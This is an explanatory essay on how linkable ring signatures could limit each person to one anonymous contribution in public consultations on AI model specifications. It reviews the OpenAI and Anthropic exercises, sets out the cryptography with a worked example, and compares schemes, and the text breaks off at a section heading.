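# Linkable ring signatures for one contribution per person in public consultations on AI model specifications, and the problem of who enrols the participants

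## How the public is consulted on AI model specifications

A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a published document in which an AI developer states how it intends its models to behave, such as whose instructions they should follow, what they should refuse, and how they should handle political questions. These documents affect many people who did not write them, and several developers have begun to ask the public what they should contain. OpenAI and Anthropic each consulted about 1,000 recruited participants, and Microsoft published its own draft for comment in September 2026.

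When anyone may join a consultation, some people may take part many times, a problem that a recruited sample mostly avoids. Checking everyone's identity is the obvious remedy, but it takes away honest participants' anonymity. A linkable ring signature is a cryptographic signature that proves its maker is one of a listed group of people without revealing which one. It also shows whether the same person has signed before. However, somebody has to decide who goes on the list, and a dishonest or careless list-keeper can enrol people who do not exist. The usefulness of these signatures for AI consultations therefore depends heavily on how participants are enrolled.

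### What a model specification does

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has changed it substantially since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a document chiefly for human readers, so that employees, users and policymakers can refer to a shared text when they debate intended behaviour. The Spec centres on a "chain of command", which assigns a level of authority to each of its rules and to each instruction from OpenAI, a developer who builds on the model, or a user. When these conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone, so a model should refuse to help build a bomb whoever asks. Much of the rest consists of defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something different. For example, a model should not abuse users by default, but it should generally agree when a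 user asks to be mocked in jest.

OpenAI trains its models toward the behaviour the Spec describes, using different methods for different kinds of behaviour, and in March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios to measure how far they comply. It usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what current models do. Models do not match the Spec perfectly, because training can lag behind a revision or teach something the Spec does not intend. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from across the company's departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes, but they do not take part in the approval.

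Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, which links text to behaviour more mechanically. The company's post *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the main steps. Anthropic writes a constitution of principles in the form "Choose the response that is more X" and assembles a large stock of prompts. For each prompt, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those picks train a preference model, whose scores then reward or penalise the main model's responses during training. A single sentence in the constitution can therefore change the outcome of many comparisons.

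In 2023 Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude was a list of 58 principles that employees had compiled, partly from outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The constitution it published in January 2026 is much longer, is written in prose, and gives reasons as well as rules.

### OpenAI's 2025 exercise

OpenAI calls its work on public input "collective alignment". For the exercise reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

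Participants judged candidate answers to prompts and did not read the Model Spec itself. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, with four answers to each. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinion about how best to respond, and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their choice, scored some ready-made grading criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

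To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI instructed an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on data about human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

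OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept the drafts that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher could catch points that the automated method missed, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a person cannot read the responses of a much larger group.

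OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that ranking single answers does not reveal, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political persuasion. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI published the participants' data but did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

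### Anthropic's 2023 exercise

Two years earlier, Anthropic had given its participants more room to set the agenda. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public deliberations about AI. According to the project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, Constitutional AI was attractive because written principles offer a direct way to steer a model, and the public can write them.

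*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the design. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because the team depended on the company's demographic tools. Two screening questions admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The team added these questions after confused participants in pilots submitted off-topic or meaningless text. It judged the resulting bias to be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screening required more than that. In *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), Anthropic described the sample it had sought only as "roughly representative".

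Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote 30 times before they could add a statement, a rule meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

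The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria fixed in advance. Its moderators removed duplicates, entries that were hateful, meaningless or irrelevant, and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of removing it. They kept 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted.

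The votes then decided which of the 275 went into the constitution. Polis sorts participants into groups by the similarity of their votes, and here it found two. For each statement *s* the team calculated a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated share of agreement in each group:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. One supported by 99% of group A but only half of group B scores about 0.50, so a large majority cannot simply outvote a smaller group. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Staff then merged similar statements and rephrased them for training.

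The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts and values with Anthropic's. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in which constitution they used. Both models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Anthropic described this difference as clear but small.

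### Who held the decisions

In both exercises the organisers controlled who took part and how their input was used. PureSpectrum recruited Anthropic's participants, the Collective Intelligence Project screened what they wrote, and the joint team chose the rule for selecting statements. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote most of the answers that people could rank, and left the final decision to its own reviewers. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise could at least use a published formula to trace a statement from the vote to the constitution, whereas OpenAI's internal review in 2025 had no equivalent.

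Both accounts cover participants' identities in less detail. Anthropic published demographic data without names, but a company that recruits a sample and tracks its demographics ordinarily holds records that could link the data to people. OpenAI did not name a recruiter in its report or explain who could match answers to people. This may not have mattered much with 1,000 recruits, because the organisers had invited them and few outsiders had the chance to join under several names.

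On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), and described the release as a public consultation. The draft ranks the code above the policies of businesses that deploy the models, and those policies above users' preferences. Among other things, it forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

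*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Microsoft's consultation was to run for six weeks, until late October. It covered only the MAI models, not models from other developers that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft was not yet training on the draft and planned to revise it toward the end of the year, to guide model development from 2027. Commenters therefore had a chance to affect the text before any model was trained on it, though Microsoft still decides which comments to accept.

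A conventional public consultation accepts comments from anyone who wants to send them. Some writers propose going further and holding mass online consultations. In either case, no survey company vets the participants, so the organiser needs another way to tell whether 500 comments came from 500 people or from one person using 500 names.

### Why anonymity and one contribution each conflict

In a Sybil attack, one party takes part in a system under many false identities. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. If registration is free, the attacker can register repeatedly without breaking into anything, as happened on a very large scale in a US regulator's 2017 consultation on internet rules.

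A few false identities can change the result of a consultation. Suppose that Anthropic's exercise had been open to everyone, that its two groups had 500 members each, and that every member voted on every statement. A statement with 87% support in both groups scores 0.757 and goes into the constitution. One opponent then opens 25 extra accounts, which Polis places in the same group, and votes against the statement from all of them. Support in that group falls from 435 out of 500 to 435 out of 525, or about 83%. The score drops to 0.721, just under the cut-off, so the statement is excluded. Real participants voted on only a few dozen statements each, so a real attacker would probably need fewer accounts.

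An organiser who only wants good arguments can ignore repeats, since repeating an argument does not improve it. But if the organiser reports that most people favoured a change, or uses votes to decide which statements to keep, the result is meaningful only if each person contributes no more than once.

The reasons for anonymity are also practical. Many people would not want their names attached to their views on politics or sexual content, which were among the topics where OpenAI found the most disagreement. Others have more specific worries, such as an employee of the developer who thinks the specification is too permissive, a contractor who depends on the company for work, or someone living under a repressive government who wants models to discuss that government freely. If these people stay away or soften what they write, the consultation loses some of the views it most needs.

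With ordinary accounts, organisers have to trade off anonymity against limiting each person to one contribution. A website that asks only for an email address learns little about its users but stops almost nobody from contributing twice, because anyone can open several email addresses. Asking for a phone number makes false identities harder to create. Asking for a passport makes them much harder still, but gives the organiser a record connecting a passport to an opinion. Even if the organiser promises to publish comments without names and keep the record secure, participants have to trust the company, its staff, and its defences against intruders and court orders. An AI developer that used its own product accounts for the consultation would also have each commenter's chat history under the same login.

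Posting a single-use code to each person is no escape. Whoever sends the codes can write down which code went to whom.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Cryptography offers other tools, and linkable ring signatures build on three of the most basic.

A key pair consists of a private key and a public key. The private key is a very large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner's software computes the public key from it, and the owner can share the public key with anyone. This computation is easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the private key from a well-made public key in a realistic time. Generating a pair is free and takes a fraction of a second, so one person can make a million of them, and a public key alone is no evidence that it belongs to a different person from the holders of other keys.

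A digital signature is a value that the owner of a private key computes from that key and a message. Anyone with the message and the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly that message, since changing even one letter after signing makes the check fail.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint, and the only way to recover an input from its fingerprint is by guessing.

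An organiser could detect repeat submissions by having each participant submit a hash of their passport number with their comment. The hash would not reliably hide the number, because passport numbers are short and follow a known format, so a computer can hash every possible one and look for matches. A government that already holds the list of numbers would have fewer to try.

Ordinary digital signatures don't keep commenters anonymous. Suppose an organiser publishes a list of participants' public keys, one for each person, and accepts one signed comment per key. The organiser can easily catch repeats, and nobody can sign with someone else's key. But to check a signature, the organiser must know which public key to check it against, and whoever enrolled the participants knows whose key that is.

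## How a linkable ring signature detects a second contribution

Anyone can check a ring signature against a list of public keys, called the ring. The check shows only that the owner of one of those keys made the signature, whereas an ordinary signature identifies the specific key. In a consultation, the ring would be the roll, the published list of every enrolled participant's public key.

### The original ring signature

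*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced ring signatures with the example of a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's behaviour. An ordinary signature would convince the journalist but identify the source. An unsigned message sent through an anonymising service would protect the source, but anybody could have written it. A ring signature that lists the whole cabinet proves that the message came from a cabinet member without revealing which one, even to a judge who later forces the journalist to hand it over.

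In their construction, each member's public key defines a scrambling function. Anyone can run the function forwards, but only the member with the matching private key can run it backwards. A public formula combines one scrambled value for each member into a chain, and the signature is valid if the chain ends at the value where it began. The signer picks random inputs for all the other members and runs their functions forwards. Only one scrambled value in the signer's own place will then close the chain, and the signer uses the private key to find the input that produces it. A reader can run every function forwards to check that the chain closes, but can't tell which member closed it.

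The other members don't have to agree to this, or even know about it. There is also no manager who enrols the members and can reveal who signed, as there was in the group signatures proposed ten years earlier. The ring signature's anonymity is unconditional, so even someone with unlimited computing power could only guess which member signed.

However, that anonymity also hides whether two signatures came from the same person. If one cabinet member sends the journalist 50 signed letters, the journalist cannot tell whether they came from one signer, 50 signers or any number in between. The organisers of a consultation that accepted these signatures would know that every comment came from somebody on the roll, but not how many people had commented.

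*Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups* (Liu, Wei and Wong, 2004) solved this problem by adding a linkage tag, a value that is the same whenever one key signs twice in the same consultation. Like an ordinary ring signature, the scheme needs no manager or shared secrets. The paper also uses the scheme to design a voting system with no registration phase, which works only if a trustworthy list of voters' public keys already exists.

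### Keys, signing and checking

The 2004 scheme uses arithmetic modulo a large prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Everyone shares a base number g. The successive powers of g take q different values before repeating, where q, called the order of g, is also prime. A participant's private key is a random number x between 1 and q − 1, and the public key is y = g^x. Recovering x from y is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough. Modern software usually replaces these numbers with points on an elliptic curve, which take up less space, but the equations have the same form.

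The tag needs a second base, h. In the original scheme, everyone's software computes h by hashing the roll into one of the powers of g. A signer with private key x then has the tag t = h^x. For a given roll, each private key always gives the same tag, and no two keys share one.

A tag alone proves nothing, since a cheat could write down any number. The rest of the signature proves that the exponent in the tag is also the private key for some public key on the roll. It does this with two numbers for each place i on the roll, a challenge cᵢ and a response sᵢ, from which anyone can compute:

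aᵢ = g^sᵢ × yᵢ^cᵢ

bᵢ = h^sᵢ × t^cᵢ

Hashing the roll, the tag, the message, aᵢ and bᵢ together gives the challenge for the next place. After the last place, the calculation returns to the first. To make a signature, the participant's software takes these steps:

1. It computes h and the tag t.
2. It picks a secret random number u, computes g^u and h^u, and hashes them with the roll, tag and message. The result is the challenge for the place after the signer's own.
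3. It goes round all the other places, picking a random response at each and hashing to get the next challenge, until it arrives back at the signer's place with a challenge c.
4. It sets the signer's own response to s = u − xc, modulo q.

The last step closes the loop. At the signer's place, g^s × y^c equals g^(u − xc) × g^(xc), which is g^u, and the same cancellation turns the second value into h^u. The software hashed these two numbers in step 2. The signer could not have computed the response without x.

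The finished signature contains the first challenge, all the responses and the tag. Anyone can check it by starting from the first challenge, computing each place in turn, and accepting the signature if the last hash equals the first challenge. Every place looks the same to the person checking.

### A worked example

This example uses numbers too small to be secure, but they show the mechanism. Let p = 23 and g = 2, which has order 11 because 2^11 leaves remainder 1 on division by 23. Three participants have private keys 3, 5 and 7. Their public keys are the remainders of 2^3, 2^5 and 2^7 on division by 23, which are 8, 9 and 13. Suppose hashing this roll of public keys gives h = 12.

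Member 2 wants to comment. Their tag is 12^5, which leaves remainder 18. The software picks u = 4 and computes 2^4, which is 16, and 12^4, which leaves remainder 13. Real hash outputs are unpredictable, so this example assumes its hash values. Suppose hashing 16 and 13 with the roll, tag and message gives c₃ = 6.

For member 3, the software picks a random response, s₃ = 4. It computes a₃ = 2^4 × 13^6 = 4 and b₃ = 12^4 × 18^6 = 12, which hash to, say, c₁ = 9. For member 1, it picks s₁ = 7 and gets the values 2 and 8, which hash to c₂ = 10. The software then returns to member 2 and uses their private key to compute the response s₂ = 4 − 5 × 10 = −46, which is 9 modulo 11.

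The signature is therefore the first challenge 9, the responses 7, 9 and 4, and the tag 18. Anyone who checks it computes the following:

| Place | Public key | Challenge | Response | a | b | Next challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 |

The final challenge matches the one at the start, so the signature is valid.

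If member 2 sends another comment, the software picks a new u and new responses, and the challenges change too, but the tag is still 12^5, or 18. Members 1 and 3 would have produced the tags 3 and 16, so the organiser can see that one person sent both comments. With numbers this small, anyone can try all eleven exponents and find out that this person is member 2, but that search is infeasible at realistic sizes.

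Suppose another consultation has h = 16. Member 2's tag there is 16^5, which leaves a remainder of 6. Someone who sees 18 in one consultation and 6 in the other can't tell that both tags belong to the same person unless they can solve the underlying mathematical problem.

### Why a signer cannot choose a different tag

A cheat who holds one key might try to sign again with a made-up tag. At the cheat's own position in the ring, a single response has to satisfy two equations, one for the public key and one for the tag. If member 2 uses a tag whose exponent is w instead of 5, the response must equal both u − 5c and v − wc, where member 2 chose u and v earlier. Only one value of c makes these equal, and the hash produces c after member 2 has committed to everything else. With this example's small numbers, the cheat succeeds one time in eleven. With realistic numbers, the chance is about one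 in 10^76 for each attempt.

In *Unique Ring Signatures*, Franklin and Zhang gave a proof of this kind for a closely related scheme, showing that a cheat's chance of success is at most the number of hashes tried divided by q. In a correction, they credited Goldberg and Reyzin with finding in 2017 that the guarantee fails if the software leaves the tag out of the hash. In the single-signer proof on which Franklin and Zhang's scheme builds, a cheat could then fix the challenge first and solve for a tag to fit it.

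The checker must also confirm that the tag is one of the powers of g, as Franklin and Zhang's procedure requires. In the example, the powers of 2 include 18 but not 5, which equals −18 modulo 23. Raising −18 to an even power gives the same result as raising 18 to that power. If the checker skipped this test, member 2 could sign a second time with tag 5 whenever the challenge at member 2's place was even, which would take about two attempts on average.

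Nobody should be free to choose h directly. In the example, h is 12, which is the remainder of 2^10. An organiser who had chosen h by picking the exponent 10 could compute every member's tag by raising their public key to the tenth power. Member 2's public key is 9, and 9^10 leaves a remainder of 18, which is that member's tag. Producing h from a hash prevents this, because nobody then knows which power of g it is.

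The security proofs rest on two mathematical assumptions. Unforgeability, which means that nobody without a key on the roll can make a valid signature, and linkability both depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Anonymity needs a stronger assumption, called decisional Diffie–Hellman, which is that nobody given g^a and g^b can feasibly distinguish g^(ab) from a random power of g. Since h is g^k for some unknown k, a member's public key and tag are g^x and g^(kx), so anyone who could make that distinction could test the tag against each public key on the roll. The proofs also treat the hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

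*DualDory* (Bootle, Elkhiyaoui and colleagues, 2023), a faster scheme of the same kind, defines linkability precisely. A ring of n keys is linkable if even someone who holds all n private keys cannot feasibly make n + 1 valid signatures, all with different tags, for one consultation. *DualDory* also requires that nobody else can make a signature carrying an honest participant's tag, since this would make that participant look like a cheat. Together, these properties imply unforgeability. If an outsider could forge a signature, its tag would either be new, giving more tags than keys, or belong to a member, framing that member.

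### One private key for each public key

Linkability is defined by counting keys, and the count is correct only if each public key has a single usable private key. Someone who knew two private keys for one public key could raise h to each, get two different tags, and sign once with each key.

In the 2004 scheme, exponents that produce the same public key also produce the same tag. In the example, the exponents 3 and 14 both produce the public key 8 because they differ by 11, the order of g. Since h has the same order, 12^3 and 12^14 are also equal, and both exponents give the tag 3.

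Other designs need more care to stop a cheat from finding two private keys with the same public key. In *Post-Quantum Threshold Ring Signature Applications from VOLE-in-the-Head*, Chiang, Damgård and colleagues compute the public key by encrypting a known value under the private key with the encryption standard AES. AES produces 128-bit blocks, so if the public key were a single block, a cheat could find such a pair in only about 2^64 attempts, far fewer than the 2^128 that the scheme's security target requires. The scheme therefore builds each public key from several blocks, which makes a second private key infeasible to find, though one may still exist.

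Published schemes have failed at this task. In *Revisiting Linkable Ring Signatures with Logarithmic Verification Complexity*, Balla and Chaidos (2025) found that a cheat using LLRing, one of the more efficient families, could make more unlinked signatures than they had keys. The cause was unwanted structure in some of the public numbers that the proofs use, and the paper repairs it without reducing performance. An organiser would do well to choose a scheme that other cryptographers have had time to attack.

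### What counts as the same consultation

Liu and colleagues' method of computing h creates a problem when the roll changes. Suppose a consultation opens with 1,000 keys, and ten days later the organiser adds someone it had wrongly left out. The new roll hashes to a different h, so everyone's tag changes. Each of the original 1,000 participants can then sign a second contribution on the new roll, and nobody can link it to the first.

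The remedy is to compute h from a fixed label for the consultation, such as its official title and year, instead of from the roll. The organiser can then add or remove keys without changing anyone else's tag. In Bootle and colleagues' scheme, a participant signs a prefix and a message, and the tag depends only on the prefix and the private key. They call this property prefix linkability. In a consultation, the prefix would be the label and the message would be the comment.

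*Logarithmic-Size (Linkable) Threshold Ring Signatures in the Plain Model*, by Haque, Krenn and colleagues, uses the word "scope" for the same idea. In its example, voters use one key to vote for a mayor and a governor. Two votes made with the same key under the scope "mayor" link to each other, so a second vote for mayor can be detected, but a vote for mayor does not link to the same person's vote for governor. The scheme also does not rely on the random oracle model.

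The tag in Franklin and Zhang's scheme depends on the message as well as the ring. If someone signs the same text twice, the tags match, but a reworded text gets a new tag. This would suit a petition, where the organiser wants to know how many people support one fixed text, but it would not stop one person from sending 50 different comments.

For a consultation on a model specification, the organiser has to decide how much one label covers. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, for example, each participant voted on a few dozen statements. With a separate label for each statement, everyone could vote once on each, and no observer could link one person's votes to each other. But Polis, the voting platform Anthropic used, needs those links to sort participants into groups. Keeping the group-aware consensus score would therefore require each participant to have a single label for the whole exercise.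 Each participant's complete voting record would then be public, though without a name, and an unusual combination of votes might help someone guess whose it is.

### What to do with a duplicate

A matching tag shows that one key has signed twice. The organiser still needs a rule for which contribution to count, and should publish it before the consultation opens.

Counting only the first contribution is simplest. The organiser can reject later ones on arrival and publish running totals. *PLATRS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for organisations that share data on a blockchain, uses software that rejects a second submission with the same tag. However, participants cannot correct a mistake or respond to a new argument, and someone who steals a key and uses it before its owner does prevents the owner from contributing at all.

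Counting only the last contribution lets people change their minds, and the owner of a stolen key who notices the thief's comment can replace it before the deadline. Totals remain provisional until then, and a thief who waits until the final minute may leave the owner no time to respond. The result also depends on the order of contributions, so participants need to be able to check that nobody has altered it.

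Some organisers might prefer to discard every contribution from a key that signs twice. Cheats would then gain nothing, but honest people who accidentally submit twice would lose their contributions, and anyone who steals a key could silence its owner.

Anyone can copy a signature from a public list, and the copy passes the same check as the original. If duplicates cancelled each other, a stranger could cancel anybody's comment by reposting it. If the last contribution counted, a stranger could undo a participant's revision by reposting the old comment. The organiser therefore needs to ignore exact copies, for example by having participants sign a version number with their comment and counting the highest version.

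The last-counts rule with version numbers seems best for written comments, since people often improve their comments after reading other people's. People have less need to revise a quick vote on short statements, so it could use the first-counts rule.

Some designs, such as the traceable ring signatures that Franklin and Zhang describe, also reveal the identity of anyone who signs two different messages on the same issue, whereas signing the same message twice only links the two signatures. Revealing identities is too harsh for a consultation, because someone who rewrote a paragraph and sent it again would lose their anonymity.

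### Size and speed

The 2004 signature contains one response for each person on the roll, plus the first challenge and the tag. At 32 bytes per value, a signature is about 32 KB for a roll of 1,000 people and about 3.2 MB for a roll of 100,000. If all 100,000 people contributed, their signatures alone would need 320 GB of storage, because both the number of signatures and the size of each one grow with the roll.

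Checking also gets slower, because each signature requires four exponentiations for each member of the roll. If one exponentiation takes 50 microseconds, one processor core would need about 20 seconds to check one signature for 100,000 members, and about 23 days to check 100,000 signatures. An organiser could divide that work among many machines, but members of the public who wanted to check the count themselves would find that much computation a burden.

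Participants could sign on behalf of a smaller ring, say 1,000 people from the roll, and keep their signatures at 32 KB. If h comes from a label, the tags still reveal duplicates across different rings. But each contributor would hide among 1,000 people instead of 100,000.

Newer schemes avoid this trade-off. Rivest and colleagues thought a ring signature had to grow in proportion to the ring, because it had to list every member. When everyone signs for the same published roll, the signature can refer to the roll instead of repeating it. Several schemes now have signatures of logarithmic size, so doubling the roll adds only a fixed amount to each signature.

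DualDory is one of these. The organiser processes the roll once to produce a short summary, then checks each signature against it. For 1,024 members, Bootle and colleagues measured 3.31 seconds for this preparation and 74 milliseconds for each check. Signing took 3.53 seconds, but a participant's device could do nearly all of that work before the participant had written anything, leaving less than a millisecond of work for afterwards. Signing time grows in proportion to the size of the roll, so with 100,000 members each signature would take nearly six minutes of background work on the same machine.

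A signature that grows logarithmically can still be large on a short roll. A DualDory signature gains 18 large elements each time the roll doubles, and each element takes 384 bytes on the curve that Bootle and colleagues used. For 1,024 members the signature is about 70 KB, roughly twice the size of a 2004 signature. For 100,000 members it is about 120 KB, while a 2004 signature is 3.2 MB.

The smallest signatures do not grow with the group. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) listed a scheme whose signatures are always 687 bytes and take 10.4 milliseconds to check in a group of 1,024 members. The scheme also supports scopes. At that size, the signatures for 100,000 contributions would take up less than 70 MB.

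Some older schemes with constant-size signatures need someone to generate the system's public numbers using a secret and then destroy the secret, and participants have to trust that this happened. In a consultation run by an AI developer, they would have to trust the developer, or somebody it appointed, with a secret that could undermine the whole system. Bootle and colleagues designed DualDory to avoid such a setup.

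### Allowing several contributions

An organiser may want to let each person submit several ideas without revealing that they came from the same person. Choi, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed signatures for this purpose in *K-Linkable Ring Signatures and Applications in Generalized Voting*. Each member can sign up to k times without anyone being able to link the signatures. If a member signs more than k times, all of that member's signatures become publicly linked. A group of c members working together can make at most k × c unlinked signatures, the same number as they could make separately.

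Choi and colleagues developed the scheme for votes in which people rank or score candidates. With an ordinary linkable ring signature, a voter signs the whole ranking, so everyone can see all of each anonymous voter's preferences together. With k signatures, the voter can submit the preferences in separate pieces. In a consultation with k = 5, each participant could propose up to five changes to a model specification, and the organiser would know that 100 participants had submitted no more than 500 proposals.

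A consultation with this limit still needs labels, because otherwise one participant could use all five signatures to support the same proposal and be counted as five people. One that invites proposals and then holds votes on them could use a k-linkable signature for the proposals and a separate label for each vote.

The usual definition of anonymity covers only people who sign once, because anyone who learns who wrote one contribution can use the matching tag to identify the author of another. For example, a participant who tells friends that they wrote a harmless comment also reveals that they wrote a more sensitive one with the same tag. To cover people who sign more than once, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Many-time Linkable Ring Signatures*, set a system-wide threshold for how often each member may sign and prove that members who stay within it remain anonymous. Members who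 exceed it lose their anonymity.

### Versions that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem using Shor's algorithm. For the 2004 scheme and DualDory, this would affect anonymity more than the count, because a forger would need the quantum computer while the consultation was still open. Someone who wanted to identify commenters could save the published roll and signatures and wait, for decades if necessary, until such a computer was available. They could then recover every private key, compute every tag and match each comment to its author.

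*Obscura-PQ* (Azimi, 2026) makes this argument about blockchains, whose records are permanent. It applies equally to a consultation that publishes its signatures for anyone to download. An employee who criticises an AI developer's policy may not mind being identified in 30 years, but a dissident living under a repressive government might. Rivest and colleagues' signatures do not have this weakness, because their anonymity is unconditional, but they cannot be used to detect duplicates. One of Choi and colleagues' two constructions combines linking with unconditional anonymity, and its linking also resists quantum attacks.

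Azimi lists three properties that a quantum-resistant tag needs. It must be the same every time the signer uses the same secret, it must come from a secret that the signer cannot swap for another, and it must not reveal which member produced it. Azimi's scheme gets these properties from lattice problems, which involve finding small solutions to large systems of equations and which no known quantum method solves efficiently. The scheme protects payments on the Algorand blockchain, so the members of its ring are coins rather than people. Each member adds 3,072 bytes to the proof, so the proof for a ring of 1,024 would take about 3.1 MB. That is far too large for a big consultation, but Azimi chose the design because Algorand can check it in small steps.

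Other quantum-resistant schemes produce much smaller signatures. Pareek, Gangopadhyay and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Lattice-Based Linkable Ring Signatures for Anonymous and Accountable Whistleblowing*, report signatures of about 0.22 MB for 1,024 members. An earlier scheme, described in an IACR (2024) announcement, has 29 KB signatures. Checking one signature takes 128 milliseconds, or 0.3 milliseconds each when many are checked together.

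Chiang and colleagues' AES-based signatures are smaller still, at 10.09 KB for 1,024 members and 10.53 KB for more than a million. For a roll of 100,000, all the participants' signatures would fit in about 1 GB. The tag in each signature depends on the message and the ring, as in Franklin and Zhang's scheme, so an organiser would have to adapt the tag to use a consultation label.

PLATRS is faster, but it does not suit an open consultation. It signs in 9.9 milliseconds and checks in 3.9 milliseconds for 1,024 members, with signatures of 107.3 KiB. However, its tags reliably match only when people use the official software. Someone with modified software can produce two valid signatures with different tags. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues rely on an authority that can identify the signer of any signature. When two signatures for the same event carry different tags, the authority opens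 both and compares the signers. This works if each event should have only one signature, such as a hospital's approval of one data request. In a consultation, thousands of honest participants would have different tags, and the authority would have to identify all of them to find the people who contributed twice. The system publicly records each official opening, but it cannot stop the authority from decrypting signatures in private.

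The table compares these schemes for a roll of 1,024 members. The sizes for the 2004 scheme, DualDory and Obscura-PQ are calculated from their formulas.

| Scheme | Signature size | Time to check one signature | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 33 KB | Grows with the roll | No |
| DualDory, Bootle and colleagues | About 70 KB | 74 ms, after preparation | No |
| June 2025 scheme, IACR | 0.7 KB | 10.4 ms | No |
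| Chiang and colleagues | 10.1 KB | Under 50 ms, even for 4,096 members | Yes |
| April 2024 scheme, IACR | 29 KB | 128 ms | Yes |
| PLATRS, Zhang and colleagues | 110 KB | 3.9 ms | Yes |
| Pareek and colleagues | About 220 KB | Not given | Yes |
| Obscura-PQ, Azimi | 3.1 MB | Spread over many blockchain steps | Yes |

The teams used different machines and security settings, so small differences in speed mean little. The sizes are easier to compare, and they suggest that storage no longer prevents a consultation with 100,000 participants, even one that needs protection against quantum computers.

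### An anonymous channel and a public board

A ring signature doesn't reveal who made it, but the way it is sent can. If a participant sends it from a home internet connection or a logged-in account, the organiser's server also receives the connection's address or the account's details. The cabinet member in Rivest and colleagues' example therefore sends the signed story through an anonymising service. Participants in a consultation would need something similar, such as the Tor network, which passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay has the addresses of both the sender and the destination.

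Participants also need to sign on their own devices. If the organiser's server signed for them, it would see their private keys and could compute their tags.

The organiser needs a public bulletin board, a list that everyone can read and contributors can add to, but where nobody can delete or change entries unnoticed. Before the consultation opens, the board should show the roll, the label, the rule for duplicates and the closing time. Each contribution then appears with its signature and tag. Anyone can check the signatures, count the different tags and confirm that they don't outnumber the keys on the roll. Participants can look for their own tags to check that their comments have arrived.

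If the organiser kept the signatures private, it could drop comments it disliked or falsely describe them as duplicates. The cryptography would still detect real duplicates, but outsiders could not tell whether the organiser had followed the results. A blockchain is one way to keep a public board that nobody can rewrite, and several independent organisations could do the same by holding matching copies.

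Moderating comments, as the organisers of Anthropic's exercise did, is harder on a public board. But if participants sign a hash of their comment instead of the comment itself, a moderator can remove an abusive comment and leave its hash, signature and tag in place, so that anyone can still check the signature and count the tag.

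## The case for linkable ring signatures in AI consultations

No AI developer or researcher appears to have published a proposal or a trial that uses linkable ring signatures for a model specification, so the case for them draws on work about voting, surveys and identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found that decentralised governance, a related idea, had yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI. Supporters can first point to the damage that fake contributors have done to other consultations.

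### Fake contributors in earlier consultations

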